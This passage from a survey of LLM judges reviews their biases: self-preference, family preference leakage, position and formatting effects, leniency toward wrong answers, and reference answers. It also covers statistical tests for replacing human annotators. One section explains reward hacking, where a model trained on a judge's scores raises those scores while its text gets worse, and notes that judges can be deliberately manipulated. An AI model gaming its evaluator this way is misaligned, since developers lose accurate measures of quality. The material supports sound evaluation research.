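The large effect in the medical study and the small one here don't necessarily conflict. Most of Roytburg and colleagues' judges were older models, and many of their questions had a single right answer. Keeping a medical answer fixed removes differences in quality, but a judge may still rank its own answer higher, even without recognising the text, because it would recommend the same treatment. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so it isn't known whose rankings were closer to expert opinion.

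Hiding the authors' names is not enough to prevent self-preference, since the medical judges showed it in the main test without seeing the names. Revealing the names reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, and removing the rubric left it almost unchanged. Asking judges to reason before judging had inconsistent effects in Roytburg and colleagues' tests. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias of strongly biased judges by 31.5% on average by having them choose the better response separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. The simplest protection is to choose a judge that isn't related to any of the competitors.

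### Related models and preference leakage

An LLM judge that isn't one of the models being compared may still favor text from its own model family. In Awuni and colleagues' study, judges assessed text from other models in their family but never their own text. The study compared how much support each family's responses received from their own family's judge and from the other three. Yi responses, for example, received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others.

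The advantage averaged 6.7 percentage points across the four families. This is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of an AlpacaEval leaderboard, although the leaderboard uses different tasks. When the researchers held the responses fixed, Qwen and Yi had the same advantage of 7.6 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family's responses with its support for other families' responses was misleading, because Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. That comparison showed a 16-point gap for the Qwen judge and none for the Yi judge.

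Familiarity may partly explain the preference. The judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token (a word or part of a word) to text from their own model family. Accounting for this reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%, though this correlation can't show that familiarity caused the preference.

A judge can also be related to a model it evaluates through that model's training data. Suppose a team has Gemini write thousands of summaries, trains a small model on them, and then uses Gemini to compare the small model with a rival. The small model has learned to write like Gemini, so Gemini may favour it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) names this problem and defines three ways a judge can be related to the model that wrote the data: they can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or they can belong to the same family. The bias is larger when the relationship is closer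 and when synthetic data makes up more of the training set.

Preference leakage is easy to overlook because the judge and the model it evaluates have different names. A team that knows where its training data came from can choose a judge from another model family. If it can't find out, it can compare verdicts from several unrelated judges. A judge that ranks a model much higher than the others do is worth investigating, though the difference alone doesn't establish the cause.

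### Formatting and claimed authorship

A change of layout shouldn't change a text's score. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a free tool from the research organisation RAND, tests this by adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. It also paraphrases texts, makes them longer without adding facts, and submits exact copies. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, used it on four judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the average shares of verdicts that matched the expected label:

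| Version of the text | Student essays, scored 1–6 | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Security misuse (FORTRESS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Three layout changes | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changing a text's layout disrupts LLM judges more than changing its wording, but their evidence is weak. They compare each verdict with an expected label rather than with the same judge's verdict on the unaltered text, so a judge that is consistently wrong also scores low. The judges rarely gave even exact copies of the essays the expected score. Layout seems to matter on HarmBench, but each test had only about ten texts, so one or two verdicts can account for much of a difference. A better check is to compare each judge's verdicts before and after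 the change, using many more texts.

The claimed author can also affect a verdict. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich news article, describes a study in which LLMs judged identical texts differently when they had information about the source. The bias was strongest against Chinese authors, and the LLMs generally favored human authors over other AIs. The article recommends judging a text both with and without its source. For most quality ratings, a team can leave out the author's name.

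Citations can also make a text seem authoritative. In 2024, Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues added fake references or richer formatting to answers and showed the results to people and LLMs. The changes swayed both groups, to varying degrees, so a person checking an LLM's verdict may miss a bias they share.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran the broadest comparison of these problems in March and April 2026. They tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges compared pairs of responses from three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with 2,391 expert votes; JudgeBench, with 350 pairs where one response is objectively correct; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. They measured the judges' agreement with the labels on all three benchmarks, position and length bias on MT-Bench, and consistency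 on MT-Bench and JudgeBench.

On MT-Bench, the LLM judges agreed with the experts 79–85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38–0.51. The gap between percent agreement and kappa averaged 38.6 points on MT-Bench, about 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

On MT-Bench, kappas are lower than percentage agreement partly because kappa corrects for chance, and partly because the kappas include pairs that the experts called a tie, while the percentages leave them out. In the original MT-Bench study, including ties cut GPT-4's agreement with experts from 85% to 66%. If chance agreement is one third, 66% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49. Including ties therefore accounts for about half the drop from 85% to 0.49, and the correction for chance accounts for the rest.

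The gap between accuracy and kappa is small on RewardBench mainly because the judges are accurate there. When the two labels are equally common, the gap equals the share of wrong verdicts, so a judge that is right 95% of the time has a kappa of 0.90.

A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. MT-Bench kappas were so close together that small differences moved a judge several places. JudgeBench kappas ranged much more widely, from 0.27 to 0.88, and that benchmark tests correctness instead of preference.

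These are the results for seven of the judges:

| Judge | Kappa, JudgeBench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Agreement with itself (alpha), MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.88 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.33 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
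| Qwen 3 8B | 0.29 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.28 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.954 |

Qwen 3 8B, the earlier example of a repeatable but biased judge, was also one of the least accurate. It almost never changed its verdict when the answers stayed in the same order, so its changes after a swap must have come from the order. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of the same pattern. A team that only checked repeatability would have picked two of the judges most affected by position.

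The 19-point lean that Norman and colleagues report for Qwen is less certain. If every verdict named a winner, a judge with a flip rate of 18.9% could lean by at most half that rate, or about 9.5 points. Ties may explain the discrepancy, because a judge that often calls a tie chooses the first slot less than half the time even if it favors neither slot.

Norman and colleagues recommend that teams report kappa, swap the order of the answers, repeat each judgment at least three times and use at least two contrasting benchmarks. Their results come from English texts and a single prompt template. They also switched off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could, so judges that reason at length may behave differently.

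### Repeated runs, new prompts and new versions

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces random variation but doesn't eliminate it. Norman and colleagues used this setting throughout, but the judges' average agreement with themselves was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Higher temperatures make verdicts less stable. Their paper cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at 1.

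Changing a judge's prompt can alter close decisions even if most verdicts stay the same. Ansari and colleagues had their judges rank the same medical answers with and without the five written criteria. The two prompts led to the same order for 91.5% of pairs and the same top answer in 87.1% of rankings, but the full ranking of eight answers matched only 16.1% of the time. The researchers didn't report how much rankings varied across runs with the same prompt, so the prompt change may not explain all of the difference.

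A new model version can do better on one benchmark and worse on another. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.49 to 0.61 and the flip rate fell from 18.1% to 10.5%, but the flip rate on MT-Bench rose from 7.8% to 11.4%. Providers also sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name. To notice such changes, a team can keep a fixed set of texts with human labels and have the judge rescore it regularly. If the scores shift, the team should rescore the old texts before comparing new results with old ones.

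### What averaging can fix

A judge's score can be modeled as the text's quality plus a bias plus a random error. Averaging independent runs divides the typical random error by the square root of the number of runs, as with annotators, but leaves the bias unchanged because every run contains it. Suppose a judge rates its own model's summaries half a point too high and has a typical random error of 0.6 points. The combined error is √(0.5² + 0.6²), or 0.78 points. Averaging nine runs cuts the random part to 0.2 and the combined error to 0.54, but more runs can't bring the combined error below 0.5.

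Taking a majority vote over repeated pairwise verdicts can even make the bias worse, and the result looks more decisive without being better justified. If a judge has a 60% chance of choosing the first of two equally good summaries on each run, the majority of nine runs will choose it 73% of the time.

Averaging removes a bias only if the bias changes direction between runs. Swapping the order of the responses works because the advantage moves from one response to the other. Similarly, a panel of unrelated judges dilutes self-preference. On a panel with one judge from each of eight competitors, a judge that ranks its own answer 1.22 places too high raises that answer's average rank by only about 0.15 places. The dilution is uneven if some competitors share a model family with more of the judges than others do. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's mix of families altered 18.5%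 of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

A panel of LLM judges can't remove a preference that all its members share, such as one for longer answers. To detect the bias, a team needs human ratings or texts whose relative quality it already knows, such as an original and a padded copy.

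## Errors a judge misses, and text optimised for its approval

A judge can pass every test for bias and still approve a wrong answer because it can't identify the right one. It can also do well on ordinary texts but badly on texts that a developer has selected for their high scores from that judge, or generated with a model trained to get them. Agreement with people on an ordinary sample can hide both weaknesses, because such samples often contain few wrong answers and no optimised text.

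### Feedback on 366 faulty programs

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how often LLM judges catch wrong answers. Fourteen LLMs commented on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged the comments. A comment was invalid if it gave incorrect advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of those comments invalid.

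Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments (their sensitivity, with "valid" as the positive label) but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones (their specificity). Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%).

The table shows what these rates imply for a strong system, whose outputs are valid 92.5% of the time, and a weak one, whose outputs are valid 60% of the time:

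| | Judge with rates of 96% and 25% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, strong system | 90.7% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Reported pass rate, strong system | 94.4% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Correct verdicts, weak system | 67.6% | 71.7% | 60% |
| Reported pass rate, weak system | 87.6% | 68.9% | 100% |

The 87.6% comes from adding the valid outputs that the judge passes to the invalid ones that it misses:

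0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.576 + 0.300 = 0.876

A team that tested its judges only on the strong system would prefer the lenient judge to Gemini, and would rank a judge that passes everything above both. The lenient judge's pass rate would also be within two points of the true rate. The problem appears only when the same judge scores a weaker system and overrates it by almost 28 points.

Leniency also makes systems look more alike. The lenient judge would pass 93.9% of outputs from a system that is right 90% of the time, so a real gap of 30 points between that system and the weak one would shrink to about 6. Filtering with the judge would raise the share of valid outputs from the weak system only from 60% to 66%. These calculations assume that the judge's two rates are the same for every system, but a weak system's mistakes may be more obvious, and a judge would catch those more often.

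Adding more judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them.

The study covers one task, and its newest judges date from mid-2025, but a small study from November 2026 suggests that newer models can also be lenient. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human raters scored a chatbot's answers to students' questions about deferral policy from 0 to 2. The judge's average score for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 for the human raters, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.14). Their averages were almost equal (1.67 and 1.63) for whether the answers matched the policy passages the chatbot had retrieved, which the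 judge could also see.

Judges can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that, on legal questions with official answers, an LLM judge passed only 3% of the answers that people marked wrong but failed 15% of those they marked right. Some of the answers it failed were consistent with the facts but left out details. A team needs to measure both rates on its own task, with enough wrong answers to estimate how often the judge passes them. A random sample of 200 comments from the Singapore study, for example, would contain only about 15 invalid ones.

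### When the judge can't answer the question

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes a finance question about a two-year telephone lease that starts in April. The customer pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The correct expense for the first calendar year is $7,875, or nine months of the $10,500 average annual cost. A judge that confused the expense with the cash paid would calculate $3,000, so it would fail the correct answer and pass one that made the same mistake.

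To test how common this problem is, Krumdick and colleagues had finance professionals write 160 questions with answers. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six LLMs answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the LLMs then judged the answers with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person.

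These are GPT-4o's kappas with the human verdicts, split by whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly itself:

| Reference given to the judge | Pairwise, question it got right | Pairwise, question it got wrong | Pointwise, question it got right | Pointwise, question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

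Without a human reference, GPT-4o judged answers poorly when it couldn't answer the question itself. A correct reference raised its pairwise kappa on these questions from 0.30 to 0.83, so although they may be harder to judge, that can't be the main explanation. The pairwise figures are higher than a team should expect in practice, because every pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer.

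The references given to a judge have to be correct, but a model can write them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges reached an average kappa of 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. With no reference they reached 0.46, and with deliberately wrong references only 0.21. Wrong references also occur in real benchmarks. The researchers found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of the GPT-4-written references for the 40 MT-Bench questions.

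A reference answer can make judging very easy when a question has a short factual answer. The judge in *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) received the correct answers and agreed with a human annotator on 98–100% of responses. References are less useful when a task has several good solutions. In *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests whether judges can tell when an AI agent has used its software tools correctly, giving judges a reference solution sometimes made them agree less with the correct verdict. A judge may reject a valid solution because it differs from the reference.

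### JudgeBench, then and now

To build *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions that got both right and wrong answers. This gave 350 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge could not rely on differences in style between models.

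Each model judged every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. GPT-4o scored 56.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%. The best reasoning model in the paper, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, scored 80.9%.

Tan and colleagues also had four models solve the questions directly. Overall, the models were about as accurate at solving as at judging. GPT-4o, for example, scored 54.6% as a solver and 56.6% as a judge. But the relationship depended on the subject. GPT-4o judged 75% of the mathematics pairs correctly and solved only 59% of the problems, perhaps because spotting a faulty step is easier than avoiding one. In coding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly. A model's accuracy at solving a task is therefore useful evidence of how well it can judge that task, but its judging still needs to be tested directly.

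Models have improved a great deal on this test since 2024. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues measured kappas that correspond to about 94% correct verdicts for Claude Opus 4.6, 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80% for GPT-5.4. The comparison with 2024 is approximate, because the scoring rules differ and Norman and colleagues limited the judges' reasoning where possible.

Newer judges can thus handle most questions that were too hard for GPT-4o, but developers now want to evaluate models on harder ones. On hard tasks without a reference solution, all the judges in *AgentJudgeBench* were 77–82% accurate, regardless of size. A high JudgeBench score is weak evidence that a judge can assess answers to questions at the limit of what today's models can do.

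### Why high scores attract errors

An LLM judge's measured agreement with human graders may not hold for other kinds of text. *BenGER* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to grade whether solutions to German legal reasoning tasks reached the correct result. Its grades had a correlation with human grades of 0.76 for human-written solutions but 0.62 for LLM-written ones. Part of the drop could come from the LLM-written solutions varying less in quality, which would lower the correlation by itself.

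The problem is worse when a developer uses the judge's scores to choose texts. Suppose an LLM writes ten drafts of a summary and a program keeps the one the judge scores highest. Each score is the draft's quality plus the judge's error, so the winner is likely to be a good draft that the judge has also overrated. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner's score will be about 22 points above average, but its quality will be only about 11 points above average.

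In this example, choosing by score still improves the summaries, though by half as much as the scores suggest. The result can be much worse if the judge has a rare but serious weakness. Suppose 1 draft in 100 has a fault that makes the judge give it top marks. A sample of 100 ordinary drafts will contain about one such case, which barely affects the agreement figure. But if the program chooses the highest-scoring of 100 drafts, it has a 63% chance of choosing one with the fault.

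Training on the judge's scores can strengthen this effect. If reinforcement learning uses those scores as the reward, high-scoring kinds of draft, including faulty ones, become more common with each round. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive the judge for this to happen. After enough rounds, the judge's score can keep rising while the text gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

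### Russian text for a Kazakh request

Kanojia and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing for WMT26. They wanted good machine translations to use in place of human references, so they generated up to 26 candidates per document and chose among them with three automatic metrics, which were trained for the task rather than general LLMs given a judging prompt.

For 54 of the 198 documents that needed a Kazakh translation, the winning candidate was in another language, almost always Russian. For Belarusian, the figure was 63 of 198, and most of those winners were in Ukrainian. For one of the Kazakh documents, a film transcript, a fluent Russian translation got the best score from all three metrics, so reweighting the metrics could not have corrected the choice.

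The metrics agreed closely with each other across all the candidates, with correlations of 0.79–0.87, mainly because they could all tell usable translations from broken ones, so this agreement didn't show that they could rank good translations. To test that, the researchers took the candidate that people had scored highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs from WMT25. On these, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. A program that picks the best candidate has to compare good translations, and xCOMET and CometKiwi gave almost no useful information for doing so.

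The researchers fixed the language problem with a program that identifies each candidate's language and lowers the candidate's score if the language is wrong. After this change, none of the winning candidates were in the wrong language, and the average MetricX score hardly changed. However, the program sometimes mistook Indonesian for Malay and penalised correct translations.

Human evaluation later revealed another problem with relying on the metrics, which had missed a loss of quality in some of the chosen translations. Translations the method chose from a leading general model scored within 2 points out of 100 of the strongest systems in the competition, but those it chose from a specialised open translation model scored 14–17 points lower.

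### The automatic and human rankings at WMT25

The organisers of WMT25 published an automatic ranking before the human evaluation was ready, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). It combined the same three trained metrics with two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A. The organisers warned that developers had optimised some systems for these measures, which could produce "artificially inflated scores". They expected combining measures to reduce the problem but not remove it, because the trained metrics tend to agree with each other and developers may have optimised for LLM judges too.

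The measures sometimes disagreed sharply. For Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first overall and was first or joint first on all three trained metrics. GPT-4.1 scored six systems above it and gave its highest score to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came eighth overall. The choice of measures could therefore decide the winner. This doesn't show that Shy-hunyuan-MT had an unfair advantage, and the LLM judges were themselves unreliable on Egyptian Arabic.

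Kanojia and colleagues later compared the three trained metrics with the WMT25 human scores for 37 systems in seven language pairs. The average Kendall's tau between the automatic and human system rankings was 0.29 for MetricX, 0.17 for CometKiwi and 0.12 for xCOMET. Ignoring ties, MetricX ranked about 65% of system pairs in the same order as the human scores, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

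Optimisation probably explains only part of this, since the related metric COMET-22 still did worse than chrF when Lavie and colleagues left out the optimised systems. The LLM judges in the automatic ranking were probably closer to the human ranking, because GPT-4.1 ranked systems well with a similar prompt in the same study.

The human ranking replaced the automatic one only for systems that people evaluated. The organisers chose these systems by their automatic scores, typically 18 per language pair, and the rest kept their automatic rank. The human annotators may therefore never have evaluated a good system that the metrics underrated.

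### Training on an LLM judge's scores

Fluent text in the wrong language often fools metrics that work without a reference, so Kocmi and colleagues named the target language in their LLM judges' prompt. They had also hoped that these judges would be less biased towards systems that select translations by metric score. But LLM judges can serve as training targets as easily as trained metrics can, and some participants used the same judging method as a reward during training. Their systems were therefore optimised for a judge that would later rank them. The organisers didn't estimate how much this raised those systems' scores.

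Training can exploit the same weakness as selection. In 2026, Yifeng Liu, Siqi Ouyang and colleagues found that translation models trained by reinforcement learning could earn high rewards with text in the wrong language. Their result concerns reward models for translation, so it doesn't establish how often training on an LLM judge's rubric scores goes wrong.

A rubric may offer less protection than it seems. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading LLMs judge the outputs of 32 models. The judges ranked the models almost identically (a Spearman correlation of 0.99), but their scores for single outputs had a correlation of only 0.72 and were least consistent for the best outputs. The researchers argue that judges write sophisticated critiques but base their scores partly on surface features they all reward. If so, a model trained on their scores could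 learn to produce those features without improving the substance.

People can also manipulate judges deliberately. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading for legal answers, concludes that no rubric-based judge is yet robust to such manipulation.

### References, fresh human checks and separate judges

Developers who train or select text with a judge can reduce these problems by giving it a correct reference, which makes it harder for a fluent wrong answer to score well, as long as the reference doesn't come from one of the systems being compared. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the translations that Kanojia and colleagues chose as references. When they ranked the WMT26 systems by letter overlap with those references, GPT-5.5 came first, but it was eighth in the human evaluation. On the texts that also had human translations, the ranking as a whole still agreed with the human evaluation as well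 as a ranking based on those translations did.

Human checks have to use new outputs, because labels from before training describe text that the model no longer writes. A team could have people score 100 new summaries after each round of training, including some that the judge scored highest. If the judge's average score keeps rising while the human average stays flat or falls, the model is probably learning to raise the judge's scores without writing better summaries.

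The people doing this should not see the judge's verdict first. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, by the information retrieval researcher Laura Dietz, warns that people who only confirm or correct an LLM's assessment often agree with it even when it is wrong. If the team then uses their answers to improve the judge, it reinforces the judge's mistakes.

Using one judge for training and another for the final evaluation keeps the model from learning the second judge's quirks. If the final judge is unrelated to the model, self-preference won't directly raise the model's scores either. But using separate judges doesn't help with mistakes that they share, such as the invalid programming comments that all 14 models passed. For a known shared weakness, a simple program can be more reliable than another judge, as the language check was for Kazakh. Someone has to notice the weakness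 first, which is another reason for people to read some of the highest-scoring outputs.

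## Testing whether an LLM can replace a human rater

Suppose an LLM judge gives the same pass-or-fail label as the majority of three annotators on 74% of summaries. This doesn't show whether the judge could replace one of them, because individual annotators don't always match the majority either, especially on subjective tasks.

The comparison is also unfair to the LLM, because the majority includes each person's own vote. Suppose the three people and the LLM each label 80% of the summaries correctly and make independent mistakes. Each person matches the majority on 84% of summaries, because someone is outvoted only when the other two both disagree with them. The LLM has no vote, so it matches the majority on only 74%, even though it is just as accurate.

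Three recent statistical tests avoid this problem by comparing the LLM with individual people.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure called the alt-test for short. At least three people label the same sample of texts, usually 50 to 100, and the LLM labels them too. The test then has five steps:

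1. Leave out one person, Annotator A.
2. For each text, measure how well A and the LLM each match the remaining people. With categories, this is the share of those people who chose the same label. With scores, it is the typical distance from their scores.
3. Count the share of texts on which the LLM matches the others at least as well as A does, and the share on which A matches them at least as well as the LLM does. Ties count towards both shares.
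4. Subtract a margin from A's share, because the LLM is cheaper. The LLM beats A if its own share is significantly higher than the result.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several significance tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 summaries the LLM matches the other annotators better than A does on 15, A matches them better on 20, and the two tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the LLM's share is 80% and A's is 85%. With a margin of 20 percentage points, the LLM has to beat 65%, and its 15-point lead over that threshold is statistically significant (p is about 0.006). With a margin of 10 points, it has to beat 75%, and its 5-point lead could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.2).

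Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 20 points for experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowd workers. The margin is largest for experts because they cost more, so a team gains more by replacing them, and because their labels are a more reliable standard. With these margins, the LLM in the example would beat A if A were an expert, but not if A were a crowd worker with the same labels. The choice of margin can therefore decide the result. When the researchers varied it for four LLMs, the LLMs passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 30 points and failed on nearly every one with margins below 5 points. A team should choose and justify its margin before seeing the results.

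The researchers tried the alt-test on ten datasets with six LLMs, the strongest of which were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With a plain prompt, at least one LLM passed on eight of the datasets. Matching the majority more often did not guarantee a pass. GPT-4o passed on a task with 16 categories of word association, although it matched the majority on only 38% of items. That was a good result for this task, since two people agreed on only 33% of items. GPT-4o failed on MT-Bench, where it matched the majority on 68%, but this failure is less clear because each person had labelled only about 80 comparisons.

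The alt-test can also pass a judge that hardly distinguishes good texts from bad ones. In SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries, three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency with the article. A small Mistral model passed on this criterion because it also gave mostly 5s, though its scores for SummEval as a whole had a correlation of 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each criterion separately, and offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

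### The Statistical Turing Test

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, measure how a group's agreement changes when an LLM replaces one of its members. They replace each person's labels in turn with the LLM's and compute Krippendorff's alpha for each changed group. They repeat this on many random samples of the items to see how much the results vary. The LLM passes if the average alpha of the changed groups is equivalent to that of the original group, within a margin that depends on how much alpha differs between two separate groups of people.

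GPT-4o mini passed when it rated films but failed when it judged whether politicians' statements were true. In the second task, alpha was almost the same with the LLM (0.100) as without it (0.098), but the results varied too much to establish equivalence. Even random labels lowered alpha only to 0.090, because one rater in a group of 43 makes little difference and the human raters barely agreed with each other. A failure on this test can therefore mean that the data were too weak to show whether the LLM can replace a human rater.

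An LLM also fails the test if it makes the group noticeably more consistent. This suits a study of how opinions vary, because a very consistent LLM would hide some of the variation. But a team that wants accurate labels has no reason to reject a judge for being more reliable than a typical annotator.

### The AltRA-Test

Both tests need the same people to label every item, but crowd workers often label a few texts and leave, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a version without this requirement, the AltRA-Test. The team includes all three developers of the alt-test. The new test needs at least three human labels per text but not the annotators' identities.

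It uses the bootstrap, a standard method that estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data. Each round has five steps:

1. Draw as many texts as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each text, draw three of its human labels at random. Together, these form the human panel.
3. Replace one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the LLM's. This gives the mixed panel.
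4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel (R_h) and for the mixed panel (R_m).
5. Compute the margin, which is the largest acceptable loss of agreement, and add it to the difference R_m − R_h.

The margin is:

margin = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

Here k is the number of labels per text in a panel, and c is the largest acceptable increase in disagreement for a panel of k_c labels. The researchers recommend c = 0.1 and k = k_c = 3, which reduces the formula to 0.1(1 − R_h), a tenth of the human disagreement. The ratio k_c / k makes the margin smaller for larger panels, because replacing one label in ten changes alpha less than replacing one in three.

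After 300 rounds, the program sorts the results of step 5 and finds the value that 5% of them fall below. The LLM passes if this value is above zero, so the loss of agreement has to stay within the margin in about 95% of the rounds.

On SummEval, human agreement is 0.60, so the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.04 and the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56. With a prompt that asks for reasoning first, Gemini 3.1 Pro's mixed panel reached 0.65, well above the limit, while GPT-5.6 Terra's reached 0.54, below it. These averages leave out sampling error. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's panel also exceeded the limit, reaching 0.58 with its best prompt, but the model failed because its result at the 5% point was −0.02.

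In simulations with known correct labels and 200 items, 98% of the LLMs that were more accurate than the people passed the AltRA-Test, and only about 1% of the less accurate ones did. With 100 items, 88% of the better LLMs passed. At the same rate of wrong passes, more of the better LLMs passed the AltRA-Test than passed the alt-test or a one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test. On tasks with only two possible labels, only 82% of the better LLMs passed, even with 200 items.

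### Results on 20 datasets

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can process every medium, which left 201 pairings of a model with a dataset. The model passed in 71 of them (35%) with the reasoning prompt, and in 95 (47%) with whichever prompt worked best for that model and dataset. Picking the best prompt gives each model up to five chances at the same test, so luck probably explains some of the extra passes. A team can avoid this bias by choosing its prompt on one set of texts and running the test on another.

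The dataset mattered a great deal. With the reasoning prompt, every model passed on one dataset and none passed on four others:

| Dataset | Task | Human agreement | Lowest agreement allowed | Mixed panels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | Star ratings from restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77–0.79 | All 11 |
| Flickr8k-Expert | Quality of image captions | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.64–0.85 | None of 10 |
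| Measuring Hate Speech | Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.27–0.50 | None of 11 |
| Persuasion | Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.01–0.18 | None of 11 |
| Loneliness | Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.18–0.61 | None of 11 |

The four sets of failures vary in seriousness. On Flickr8k-Expert, people agreed so closely that the margin was only 0.013, and the best model missed the limit by about 0.01. On Loneliness, people agreed even more closely, but replacing one label in three with the best model's reduced agreement from 0.90 to 0.61. That model's labels evidently reflected a different standard from the one the annotators shared.

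Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while GPT-5.6 Terra and the much smaller open model Gemma 3 12B each passed on 8 of 17. In 49 of the 71 passes with the reasoning prompt, the mixed panel agreed more closely than the all-human panel.

About 100 items were often enough for a model to pass. The researchers took the models that passed with 300 items and looked for the smallest sample on which each would still have passed. The average for a typical model was 111 items. This doesn't show how many items are needed to detect a bad judge, since the calculation includes only judges that passed.

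One dataset, CIFAR-10H, allowed a direct check of the test's verdicts because its small photographs have known correct labels. The average annotator chose the correct label 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

But the verdict can depend on which test a team uses. The researchers ran the AltRA-Test and the alt-test, with its 10-point margin, on the nine datasets that met the alt-test's requirements. The verdicts matched in 68 of 94 cases. On SummEval, six of the 11 models passed the alt-test and only two passed the AltRA-Test. SummEval's many 5s for consistency may explain the difference, because alpha corrects for chance agreement and the alt-test's usual scoring does not. On an irony dataset, nine models passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the alt-test. Without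 correct labels, nobody can tell which test was right. However, a team that runs both and reports the more favourable verdict will approve too many judges.

### Passing against weak or divided annotators

The test compares a judge with the annotators in the sample, so careless annotators are easier to replace. A judge could match WMT's English–Russian annotators, for example, and still miss most of the errors that experts marked. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could choose weak annotators on purpose to justify using an LLM. They recommend reporting how well the annotators agree and, if agreement is low, using more texts and a margin below 10 points.

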